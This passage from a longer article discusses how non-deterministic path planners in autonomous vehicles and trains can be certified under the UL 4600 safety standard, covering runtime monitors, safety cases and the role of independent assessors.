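Some safety engineers would exclude non-deterministic algorithms. In a comment on *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, a reader with many years in railway signalling compared making them safe to making Russian roulette safe without removing the bullet. The reader argued that complexity makes systems less safe and that non-determinism makes them much harder to analyse and test. Railways also have a known safe state, whereas a car in a snowstorm may have an accident if it continues, and its passengers may freeze if it stops.

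Koopman agreed that making such systems safe is a challenge and gave it as a reason for working on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Under his envelope proposal, developers can accept variation in the planner if they can limit its effects and support that limit with evidence. A monitor can reject a bad path before the vehicle follows it, whereas Russian roulette has no such check between the random draw and the harm.

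The objection is strongest when the monitor shares the planner's sensors or has no safe response. It is a less convincing argument for deterministic planners, since the simulated aircraft varied even without random draws. Removing the draws makes faults easier to reproduce, which is a good reason to remove them if a deterministic planner drives equally well. But it does not solve the problems of perception and safe stopping.

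Haxthausen and colleagues report a similar limit in railways, where existing standards forbid AI-based software above the lowest of four safety integrity levels. In a thought experiment, they strictly separated AI-based parts from conventional ones and concluded that UL 4600 could support certification of autonomous freight and metro trains. They ruled out high-speed trains because obstacle detection was reliable only up to 120 km/h.

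### What UL 4600 requires

The third and current edition of UL 4600 was published in March 2023. It added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Under the standard, the developer has to write a safety case for a given use in a given environment. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard requires no particular technology or design, so a developer may use a randomised planner.

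The standard's scope statement does not mention non-determinism or repeatability, but it requires developers to consider every topic on the standard's lists and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it (UL, 2023). For example, they can exclude snow from the conditions in which the vehicle operates, but must still deal with unexpected snow. In UL's example, the developers argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough where it operates for the extra risk of such stops to be acceptable.

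According to Haxthausen and colleagues, Section 8 of the standard covers the driving functions, including planning, and requires developers to analyse the hazards and explain how the design reduces them. For a randomised planner in the alley, the hazards would include rounds in which it finds no route and approaches in which it repeatedly changes its planned path. The developer could offer tests over many seeds as evidence of how often these occur, and unit tests of the monitor as evidence that it rejects dangerous paths. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a template for arguing that a system combining a learned component with a monitor is safe.

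*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this approach gives developers considerable freedom over what "safe" means, because the safety case itself defines acceptable risk. The standard requires an independent assessor, but that person may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. A tester who needs repeatable runs should therefore agree on seeds, saved states and logs with the developer before the design is final.
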